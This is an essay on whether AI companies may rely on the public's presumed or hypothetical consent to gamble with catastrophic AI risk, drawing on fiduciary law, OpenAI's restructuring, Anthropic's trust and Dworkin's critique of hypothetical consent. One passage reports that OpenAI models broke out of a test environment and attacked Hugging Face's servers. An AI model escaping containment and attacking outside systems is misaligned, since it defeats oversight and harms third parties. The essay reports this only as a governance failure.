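# AI labs that act for humanity: would the public's presumed consent permit them to risk catastrophe?

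## What is the argument that the public would consent?

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) say their purpose is to benefit humanity. Some of their leaders and employees also say that AI could kill everyone or end human control over the future. The three most relevant companies here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Many people in the field expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

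In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the form that American law requires of a company about to sell shares to the public. In a letter to investors included in the filing, the founders said they had started Anthropic largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers" (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic also warned in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to list every hazard they can think of, so the warning alone is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks such an outcome is. Still, an investor who reads it can decline to buy the shares, while a farmer in Peru who has never heard of Anthropic faces the same chance of dying and has no such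 choice.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes a similar point with a taxi. The driver reaches a bridge that has begun to open and asks the passengers whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers say no, but the driver did ask. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives, in Häggström's view, a new model may put at risk.

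A lab can reply to this that although nobody can ask eight billion people, they would say yes if asked, because they stand to gain far more than five minutes. According to this public-consent argument, a lab is permitted to impose catastrophic risk because the public it serves would agree to the gamble. Catastrophic risk here means a chance of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

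### What the labs say they are for

The strongest wording comes from OpenAI's Charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary holds power over another's affairs and must use it loyally for that person, as a trustee does. In keeping with that duty, OpenAI also promised to work to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It promised too that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

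OpenAI has since published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated April 26, which keeps the mission sentence, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It drops the Charter's fiduciary duty, its pledge on conflicts of interest and its promise to stop and assist. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compares the two texts and draws attention to the missing promise to step aside. Altman instead expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI would then stay in the race and collaborate, rather than leave it on a stated condition as the Charter promised.

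It is a little unclear whether the Charter still stands. Altman does not mention or withdraw it in the principles, and OpenAI still had it on its website in June 2026. That month OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda in which it described its work as "guided by five core principles", the ones from April, and again left out the Charter. So OpenAI has not retracted its published promise of a fiduciary duty, but it no longer introduces itself with that promise. Altman also promised in the principles to be open about when, how and why they change, but he gave no reason there for leaving out the fiduciary duty.

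OpenAI's nonprofit also changed the mission statement in its US tax filings. In its forms for 2022, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the form covering 2024, it was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, takes the loss of "safely" as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He may be right, but the wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because the newer sentence is nearly identical to the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, which OpenAI wrote when it was still a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now holds about a quarter of the business, uses the same sentence.

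Anthropic's wording has changed less. The company is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose board must consider interests besides those of shareholders. Willison (2026), a programmer who went through its incorporation papers, found one change. The 2021 version gave the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions changed this to "the long term benefit of humanity". In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic says that it tries to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run" and that AI could "pose unprecedented risks to humanity if things go badly". It also defines its "users" to include anyone its technology or actions affect, which would make everybody a user, willing or not.

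In material such as *Finding humour in AI*, Google DeepMind says its mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and describes the work as "in service of society's needs and expectations". On its main page about itself, it promises to work to "ensure AI benefits everyone". All three companies speak of benefit, but only OpenAI has claimed a fiduciary duty, and none of them claims in these texts that anyone outside the company gave it the job of benefiting humanity.

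### How large a risk their leaders see

People in the industry use "p(doom)" to mean a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has said about 20%. These numbers do not all measure the same thing, because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

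Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was more specific in September 2026. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His warning followed the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic and who accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger called the risk from models now on sale low. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he was worried about superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. Altman has been less willing to give a figure, and told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

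All of these are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the chance at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is giving a gut feeling. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. But the argument about consent does not need a precise figure. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 deaths on average. He is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, and does not base a moral verdict on that calculation alone. Hubinger's figure is not tiny, however, and by the same arithmetic a 10% chance comes to 800 million deaths.

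### Acting for people, and having their consent

Someone who acts for another person may be serving a principal or a beneficiary. A woman who hires an agent to sell her house is the agent's principal. The agent acts on her behalf and by her authority, and she can dismiss him. A child whose grandmother left money in a trust is a beneficiary. The trustee is a fiduciary and must manage the money for the child's good, but the child never appointed the trustee and cannot tell the trustee what to buy. One person can be both principal and beneficiary, as the house seller is. The difference is authorization, an act by which people entitled to decide give someone else the right to act. A company can make humanity its beneficiary by announcing that it will work for humanity's good, but it cannot make humanity its principal without authorization from humanity's side.

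That something would ordinarily be consent, a word people use for at least four things. Actual consent is permission that a person really gives, in words or by a recognised sign. For example, a man asks to borrow his neighbour's ladder, and she nods. Tacit consent is actual consent given through conduct. Someone who orders from a restaurant menu with prices on it has agreed to pay, though nobody mentioned money.

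Presumed consent is a best guess at what a particular person would say if asked, which others act on without permission because they cannot ask. For example, if water is running out under the door of a flat whose owner is on a long flight, a neighbour with a spare key can presume the owner's consent to go in and turn off the tap. Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under stated conditions that do not hold, such as being fully informed or rational. For example, a hiker who has chosen the short path down a mountain hypothetically consents to the long one if she would choose it on learning that a landslide has cut the short one.

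Presumed and hypothetical consent are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as "she would agree". The neighbour with the key is guessing what the flat's owner would say, given her actual opinions and habits, and the owner can say whether the guess was right when her plane lands. The hiker's friend is describing what the hiker would say if she were better informed. Asking the hiker now would not test that claim, because she would give the wrong answer without the facts. "The public would agree to the gamble" can likewise be a prediction about what people would say with their present beliefs, in which case a good opinion poll is direct evidence. It can also be a claim about what they would say if they understood AI as well as the people who build it, in which case a hostile poll does not refute it.

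### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the public-consent argument runs as follows.

1. The lab acts for humanity.
2. Where nobody can ask everyone, the fact that people would agree can stand in for their agreement.
3. The gamble is in people's interest, because what they stand to gain outweighs the chance of catastrophe.
4. So people would agree to the gamble.
5. The lab may act on its own judgement that this is so.

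The conclusion is that the lab may go ahead without asking the public. Step 1 is meant to explain why this company in particular would be entitled to gamble with the world. Step 2 is a general rule about consent, which a defender would apply to burst pipes as well as to AI. Moving from people's interest in step 3 to their agreement in step 4 assumes that people agree to what is good for them. Step 5 specifies who judges whether the public would agree. Somebody could accept steps 1 to 4 and still hold that a parliament, a regulator or a referendum should make that judgment.

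Two similar arguments don't rely on consent. The first weighs consequences: if the expected good of building advanced AI exceeds the expected harm, then building it is right, whatever the public would say. Someone who believes this needs only step 3. The second is that someone will build the technology in any case, so it is better for a careful lab to be among the builders. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, leans toward this view when he describes humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". If the danger is coming regardless, a lab has little need to claim that anyone agreed to it. The public-consent argument adds that the lab would be taking the risk on the public's behalf and, in a sense, with its permission. That is a much more comfortable position for a company that says it works for everyone's benefit.

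### Which steps people actually state

Lab leaders rarely state the argument in full, so this version is a reconstruction. Some of its steps are much easier than others to find in what lab leaders and their defenders say.

Every mission statement above includes step 1, that the lab acts for humanity. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI describes its "first commitment" as building "AI in service of humanity".

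Leaders assert step 3, that the gamble is in people's interest, nearly as often, but they tend to state it as a belief about AI in general, without giving a probability of disaster. Altman strongly believes that AI "will be hugely beneficial on the whole", and in the same passage accepts a duty to prevent catastrophic harm. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, 2026, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while arguing for limits on how far it may get ahead of people. Amodei sounded more cautious that autumn, when he said "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

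Defenders outside the companies more readily weigh the risk against the benefit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Häggström recounts that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. Aaronson would accept that risk because many other things threaten to wipe out humanity and AI might prevent that. His figure is only his own limit, and it is well below the estimates from Amodei, Musk and Hubinger.

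The steps that leaders leave unstated are step 2, that hypothetical agreement can replace actual agreement, and step 4, that people would in fact agree. Häggström, who criticises the labs' conduct, grants that informed consent as doctors practise it does not carry over neatly to projects that affect millions. If every affected person had a veto, nobody could build anything large. Häggström instead proposes democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know the subject. A lab that wants to go ahead before any such election, and still say that it acts for the public, has to rely on step 2 and appeal to what the public would have said.

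On step 5, whether the lab may be its own judge, the companies' statements don't match their procedures. Altman writes that key decisions about AI should come through democratic processes, "and not just made by AI labs". Anthropic told City AM that it would like the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way of pacing the release of powerful models. Yet in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI gives itself the job of steering AI: "Our responsibility is to guide that power toward broad, lasting benefit." In Altman's account of how OpenAI handles uncertainty, the company also does the learning itself. "We will not get everything right," he writes, "but we will learn quickly and course-correct." OpenAI once hesitated to release GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of its effects on society. Altman now calls that worry misplaced but credits it with leading to "iterative deployment",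 in which the company releases systems step by step and adjusts based on what happens.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its 2023 rules for dangerous capabilities, is a more detailed example of the same habit. As Häggström describes it, OpenAI tests a model in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. It grades each area from low to critical, gives the whole model its worst grade, and uses that grade to decide whether it may release the model. OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs the tests and makes the decision itself.

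## Does a mission to benefit humanity give a lab authority to act for it?

Suppose a man finds out that his neighbour keeps her life savings in an account that pays no interest, and he resolves to manage the money for her good. He is a skilled investor and wants nothing for himself. He still has no right to move any of it, because she has not made him her agent. If he gets hold of her password and buys shares, he wrongs her even if the shares go up.

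The first step of the public-consent argument, that the lab acts for humanity, is ambiguous in the same way. A lab may mean only that it aims to benefit humanity, which may well be true, or it may mean that it has a right to make decisions that belong to humanity. The argument needs the second claim, since good motives alone don't explain why one company may risk other people's lives.

A mission to benefit people doesn't give an organization authority to put them in serious danger. A charity can dig a well for villagers without their authorization if it spends its own money, has permission to use the land, and leaves them free to ignore the well, because it then takes no decision that belongs to them. But if the drilling had a one-in-ten chance of poisoning the village's only spring, the charity would need the villagers' permission, even though the well is meant to help them. A lab that offers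 people a chatbot is roughly in the position of the charity with the harmless well, but a lab that builds something it thinks might kill people needs their permission, as the charity drilling near the spring does.

### How fiduciary power arises

Fiduciary power usually arises by agreement, as when a client hires a solicitor or a woman signs a power of attorney so that her son can run her bank account. Sometimes it arises by law or court order, as when a judge appoints a guardian for a man with advanced dementia. It can also arise when someone voluntarily takes on a role, such as trustee under a friend's will, even though the children who will benefit did not choose him.

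Humanity has not agreed to let the labs act for it. ChatGPT's users accept terms of service, but those terms cover their use of the product, and billions of people have never used it. No legislature or court has appointed a lab to act for the world either. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, but that is not such an appointment, since the state will incorporate almost any company whose founders file the forms and pay the fee. The remaining possibility is that a lab undertakes to act for humanity, and OpenAI can fairly be described as having done so when it declared in its Charter that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity.

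James Edelman, a judge of Australia's highest court, has given the account most favourable to that idea. In *When Do Fiduciary Duties Arise?* (2010), he argued that fiduciary duties come from voluntary undertakings, much as a builder's duties come from what he agreed to build, and do not attach automatically to recognised categories of people such as trustees or solicitors. An undertaking is read as a reasonable person would understand it in its circumstances, so a company could not avoid the duties by saying that it privately meant nothing by its words. On this view OpenAI's sentence might well create duties, though a court would first have to decide whether a reasonable reader would take it for a binding commitment or a statement of ideals. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which speak only of benefit, have undertaken less.

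But an undertaking binds only the person who gives it. The man with the investment skills can make himself answerable to his neighbour by promising to look after her money. His promise doesn't give him access to her account, because only she can grant that. Edelman's theory therefore explains how a lab could come to owe humanity something, but not how it could gain the authority to decide things for humanity.

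Paul Miller, a law professor at Notre Dame, starts from power instead of promises. In *The Fiduciary Relationship* (2014), he describes a relationship in which one person holds discretionary power over another's significant practical interests. He means legal power, a kind of authority, not the mere ability to affect someone. The fiduciary acts in another person's place and uses a capacity that came from somebody else. For example, an agent's signature binds the client because the client could have signed for herself and let the agent do it. On Miller's account, fiduciaries must be loyal because the power is in effect a means that belongs to the other person, so only that person's purposes may guide its use.

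If Miller is right, we have to ask where a lab's power over humanity could have come from. OpenAI's founders and donors could give their own money, which the directors of its nonprofit hold on charitable terms. But the donors could not give away the right to decide whether a farmer in Peru runs a 10% risk of death, because they never had it. The lab does have power over the farmer, but it is the sort a dam owner has over the town downstream, whose people will drown if the dam fails. Nobody thinks this entitles the owner to decide on the town's behalf how much risk of drowning to accept.

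When someone without authority starts to manage trust property as though he were the trustee, English lawyers call him a trustee *de son tort*, roughly "a trustee by his own wrong". Judges hold him to a trustee's duties, so he has to account for the property and make good the losses he causes, but they do not conclude that his meddling has earned him the office. A self-appointed fiduciary of humanity would be in much the same position, because taking on a fiduciary's duties would not give it permission to act for humanity.

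### Parents, states and labs

A defender can answer that plenty of legitimate authority doesn't rest on consent. Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, two law professors, build a theory on this fact in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). Following Immanuel Kant, they argue that parents bring a child into the world without her consent, and she cannot look after herself, so the parents owe her care and hold the powers they need to provide it.

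Most citizens never agreed to their state either. Kant argued that it can have authority over them anyway, because people who live side by side will disagree about their rights, and if each enforces his own opinion, everyone is subject to other people's private wills. A public authority that makes general laws for all of them can end this. Criddle and Fox-Decent conclude that a state holds its powers as a fiduciary, meaning that the law entrusts it with power over people who cannot exercise that power for themselves, on condition that it acts on their behalf. They argue that international law likewise gives a state sovereignty on terms that also protect outsiders, such as refugees at its border.

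A state can claim to act for the people it rules only if it meets strict conditions. It must treat them as equals, show proper concern for their interests, and respect human rights. It may not treat them merely as tools for somebody else's ends or leave them exposed to arbitrary power. If it suspends some rights in an emergency, it must give its reasons publicly and let people contest them.

A lab might use the theory to argue that eight billion people cannot decide together how to develop AI, just as an infant cannot decide on her own medical care, and that there is no world government to decide for them. Somebody will hold this power, the lab might say, and a lab that holds it as a fiduciary for everyone, under the conditions above, has authority in the same way a parent or a state does.

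I find this the most serious defence of step 1 – but the comparison with parents fails quickly.

Parents decide for an infant because she has no judgement of her own yet, and their authority shrinks as she grows up. The farmer in Peru is an adult with opinions. She lacks a way to combine them with everyone else's, which states already partly provide through legislation and treaties.

The comparison with states is closer, but it counts against the lab. On Kant's account, states exist to stop private parties from imposing their own judgement on everyone else, and a company that decides how much risk of extinction the world should bear is doing just that. To claim a state's authority, the company would also have to meet the conditions for it, which include letting the people under its power contest its decisions, and put their interests ahead of its own revenue.

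A defender can still point out that states have been slow and that someone must act in the meantime. People do accept temporary authority in some cases. A passer-by at a road accident may direct traffic until the police arrive, though nobody appointed her. This would support a lab that takes charge of reducing a danger others have created and hands over as soon as a public body is ready. It doesn't support a lab that adds to the danger, unless the danger is coming anyway and the lab's presence makes it smaller. That exception relies on the inevitability argument, which doesn't need anyone's authorization.

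### Who acts for the public in charity law

OpenAI has a better claim than its rivals to a legal relationship with humanity, because a charity controls it. In an ordinary private trust, the beneficiaries are identifiable people, such as three grandchildren, who can sue a trustee who squanders the fund. If all three are adults and understand the facts, they can also approve a risky investment in advance, and then they cannot sue the trustee for making it if it fails.

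A charity serves the public or some open-ended part of it, such as the sick of a city. Nobody can list these beneficiaries, whom lawyers call indefinite, so nobody can collect their approval. An individual member of the public usually can't sue a charity, but in the United States the state attorney general can investigate it, take it to court and settle the case on the public's behalf. In California the attorney general can also let an outsider sue in the public's name, which lawyers call relator status. Other critics can only petition, as a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations did in April 2025 when they asked Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

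Charity law makes humanity a beneficiary and gives a public official the job of protecting its interests. But it has no procedure for humanity to consent, so the public cannot excuse a charity's directors the way the three grandchildren can excuse their trustee.

### What California and Delaware accepted

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, and in 2024 it proposed to end that control. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review that October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes her as the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom it identifies as "all of humanity". After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge and to turn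 the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. In late October 2025 both attorneys general declined to object in exchange for commitments from OpenAI.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets these out in numbered clauses. Under clause 5, the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". This duty is the closest that any of the labs' legal papers comes to the Charter's promise. Clause 4 also requires the business to publish the Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Charter therefore has more standing than Altman's silence about it in 2026 suggests.

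Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two advocacy groups who opposed the restructuring, checked each commitment in September 2026. Its findings on the clauses that matter most for safety are below. "The business" means the public benefit corporation, and "the committee" means the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee.

| California clause | What OpenAI agreed to | What Not For Private Gain found |
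|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the directors of the business consider only the mission, and not stockholders' money | The rule is in the company's charter, but compliance is in doubt after the year's security incidents |
| 9 | The committee has a contractual right of approval over the business's safety and security actions | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| 10 | The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and may observe the business's board meetings | Zico Kolter remains chair |
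| 11 | The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Kolter testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice |
| 14 | Within a year, at least one more director serves only on the nonprofit's board | OpenAI had named nobody yet |
| 17 | The business reports publicly each year on its progress toward the mission | No report yet |

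Clause 11 is the most substantial of these. It lets part-time directors of a charity stop a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars from releasing a product, and Kolter said nobody had pushed back when they used the power. But Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The campaign could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier containment failures, some of which went back to May. Those failures happened during training and testing, before any release the committee might have halted.

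The larger weakness is that the boards of the nonprofit and the business have nearly the same members, so the directors meant to supervise the business on the nonprofit's behalf are often supervising themselves. Clause 21 addresses this by requiring annual training on fiduciary duties, which the business's own compliance officer helps to provide. When OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince as directors in July 2026, it put them on both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board and the committee. If he is not also on the business's board, he counts as one of the two such directors Delaware requires the nonprofit to have. California's narrower clause refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which read literally means someone who was already serving in October 2025.

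In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could still reduce that risk.

Formal control has failed at OpenAI before. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors fired Altman, but he was back four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). One critic told Fortune (2026) that the present directors are no more constrained than those of 2023. The campaign Not For Private Gain called the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission, but also "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal (*Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring*, 2025).

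The attorneys general's decision on OpenAI is the closest thing to authorization that any AI company has, but it was about how to arrange a company. Attorney General Jennings, who legally represents humanity, examined OpenAI for a year, bargained over safety and let the restructuring go ahead. She wanted the safety mission to come first, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control and get a fair deal in money and access to technology. She hired an investment bank to help with the review. Her office's announcement contains no estimate of the chance of catastrophe and no judgement about what chance would be tolerable.

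Bonta's side of the agreement is just as narrow. Under clause 22 he agreed not to object to the recapitalization, provided that what OpenAI had told him was complete and accurate. Under clause 28 he reserved all his rights. His agreement not to object to the restructuring therefore does not authorize whatever harm OpenAI might later cause.

An attorney general also could not have accepted a risk of death on behalf of the people a charity serves, because her job is to hold the charity to its purpose. Only voters in Delaware, which has about a million inhabitants, can remove its attorney general. She technically represents the farmer in Peru, who has no way to instruct her. Neither review covered Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

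### Who else can enforce OpenAI's mission

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, claiming that Sam Altman and others had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gift. After three weeks of testimony in a federal court in Oakland, a nine-person jury rejected his claims on May 18, 2026.

The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, after the three-year time limit had passed, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that their verdict was advisory and that they reached it in less than two hours. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

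The jury ruled against Musk on a time limit, and *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a University of Western Australia commentary, calls such a ruling "a statement about timing, not purpose". The verdict therefore does not support what OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters, which was that the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts".

The case settled little about who may enforce the mission. The Daily Journal reports that Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to dismiss the suit as too late, because Musk's version of events might have put his claims within the time limit. So a very large donor got as far as a trial, which is further than a member of the public could expect to get. Musk was suing as a donor, asking the court to hold OpenAI to the terms on which it took his money. Even if he had won, those terms could have stopped OpenAI from doing certain things, but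 they could not have given it the consent of people who had donated nothing.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which no charity controls, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose most of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain the design, which they helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trust has five voting trustees who serve one-year terms. It holds Class T shares, which carry the power to elect directors but have almost no financial value. This is meant to let people with no money at stake pick the majority of a board that will face decisions of great consequence for everyone else.

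Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues compare this to the way a hospital board chooses its own new members. No government, electorate or outside body has a vote, so every appointment traces back to Anthropic's original choice.

Humanity is not the legal beneficiary of Anthropic's trust. The lawyers made it a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a goal rather than to benefit particular people. The goal is for Anthropic to combine profit with developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Because the lawyers used a Delaware statute for non-charitable purposes, the attorney general does not represent the public here, although she does with OpenAI. Only the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can enforce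 the trust. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change it without the trustees' agreement, a power that Morley and colleagues call a failsafe.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the trust kept its main power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects and removes a majority of the board's directors. The seven co-founders also gained a new power through a company they own, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors share the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy.

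Anthropic's trust had four trustees and an empty fifth seat when the company filed to go public, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees were Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All four are distinguished and have experience of public service, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that the trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

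It is harder to tell how firmly the trustees hold their power. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule them. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post from shortly before the filing, loops (2026) found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Anthropic describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The trustees exercise that check mainly by choosing directors. They do not approve individual models, and they lack the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release.

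Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against humanity's long-term benefit and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations gives those people no right to sue to enforce this duty. Only stockholders can sue, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Since November, the farmer in Peru would therefore have to own $2 million of Anthropic's stock before she could ask a court to make its directors weigh her interests properly.

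## Can consent that was never given justify anything?

According to the second step of the public-consent argument, where nobody can ask everyone, the fact that people would agree can stand in for their agreement. A defender of the labs can therefore admit that nobody appointed them to act for humanity. Most of us accept something like this in small matters. If a tap is left running while a flat's owner is on a plane, we think a neighbour with a spare key may go in and turn it off. But philosophers have disagreed for half a century about whether the fact that someone would have agreed justifies anything, and those who think it does have set limits that a lab would find hard to meet.

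### A contract nobody made

The best-known objection began as a criticism of John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions. He argued that people in this "original position" would choose his two principles of justice. Roughly, everyone should have the widest political liberty that all can share, and inequalities of wealth or power should exist only where they benefit the worst off.

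The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), assumed for the sake of argument that people in John Rawls's original position would choose Rawls's principles of justice. He then asked why this should matter to anyone alive, since no group ever made the agreement. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract.

Dworkin gives the example of two poker players who find, halfway through a hand, that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing in the hand. The other refuses because he knows he is about to win and wants the pot. The first player may be right that his opponent would have agreed to this if somebody had raised the possibility before the game. But the opponent never made an agreement, so he is not breaking one. In Dworkin's view, "you would have agreed" is just a way of pointing out that the proposal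 is so fair that only someone with money riding on the hand would object. If the opponent could show that the proposal was unfair, the first player would have no argument left.

It also matters why the opponent would have agreed. If he would have given in only because his friend insisted and he badly wanted to play, he can admit that and still say he is lucky the subject never came up. Some people might accept the AI gamble just as reluctantly, if a lab told them that somebody was going to build superintelligence whatever they said. Their agreement would suggest that they felt cornered, but it would be poor evidence that they thought the gamble was fair.

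What people would have agreed to also depends on what they knew at the time. Dworkin gives the example of a man who would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court, Dworkin points out, could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to on Monday. Similarly, a woman who would have welcomed OpenAI's plans in 2018 isn't committed to them today, and she may think differently once she has heard Hubinger's estimate of the danger.

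Dworkin allowed an exception. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, has every reason to think he would want a transfusion, and gives him one. Later the man condemns the doctor, perhaps because he has since converted to a religion that forbids transfusions. His likely consent still helps to justify the transfusion, because he was inclined to accept one at the time. He lost nothing by not being asked, since he would have said yes. A lab's best hope is to show that the public is more like this man than like the poker player.

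### Whether the reasons do all the work

The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, distinguishes two objections that are easy to confuse. One is that consent is a power that has an effect only when someone uses it, just as water relieves thirst only when it is actually there.

The other objection starts from the question of why the unconscious patient would have agreed to the transfusion. Presumably she wants to go on living, is afraid of death, and cares about people and projects that she would lose. Those seem to be good enough reasons to give her the blood, whether or not anyone mentions consent. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, it runs like this:

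1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would consent to it.
2. The patient would consent because of her reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of the patient's reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

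The same reasoning applies to a lab as to the doctor. If a lab may build superintelligence because the public would agree, and the public would agree because superintelligence would cure diseases and make people richer, then the cures and the wealth justify building it. This is step 3 of the public-consent argument, that the gamble is in people's interest. The lab might be right about that, but it would be defending itself by the consequences and could no longer claim to have the public's permission in any sense.

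Judith Jarvis Thomson made the same objection in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), where she held that the justification comes from "whatever it is about the thing that makes it worthy of consent". The philosopher David Estlund, in *Normative Consent and Authority*, reads this in two ways. Thomson may mean that being worthy of consent is what matters, in which case consent is still part of the explanation. Or she may mean that only the underlying features matter, such as the fact that the transfusion will save a life. Estlund replies to the second reading that a reason doesn't stop being a reason because there is a deeper one behind it. If a boy throws a ball and it breaks a window, both the throw and the ball's impact explain the broken window.

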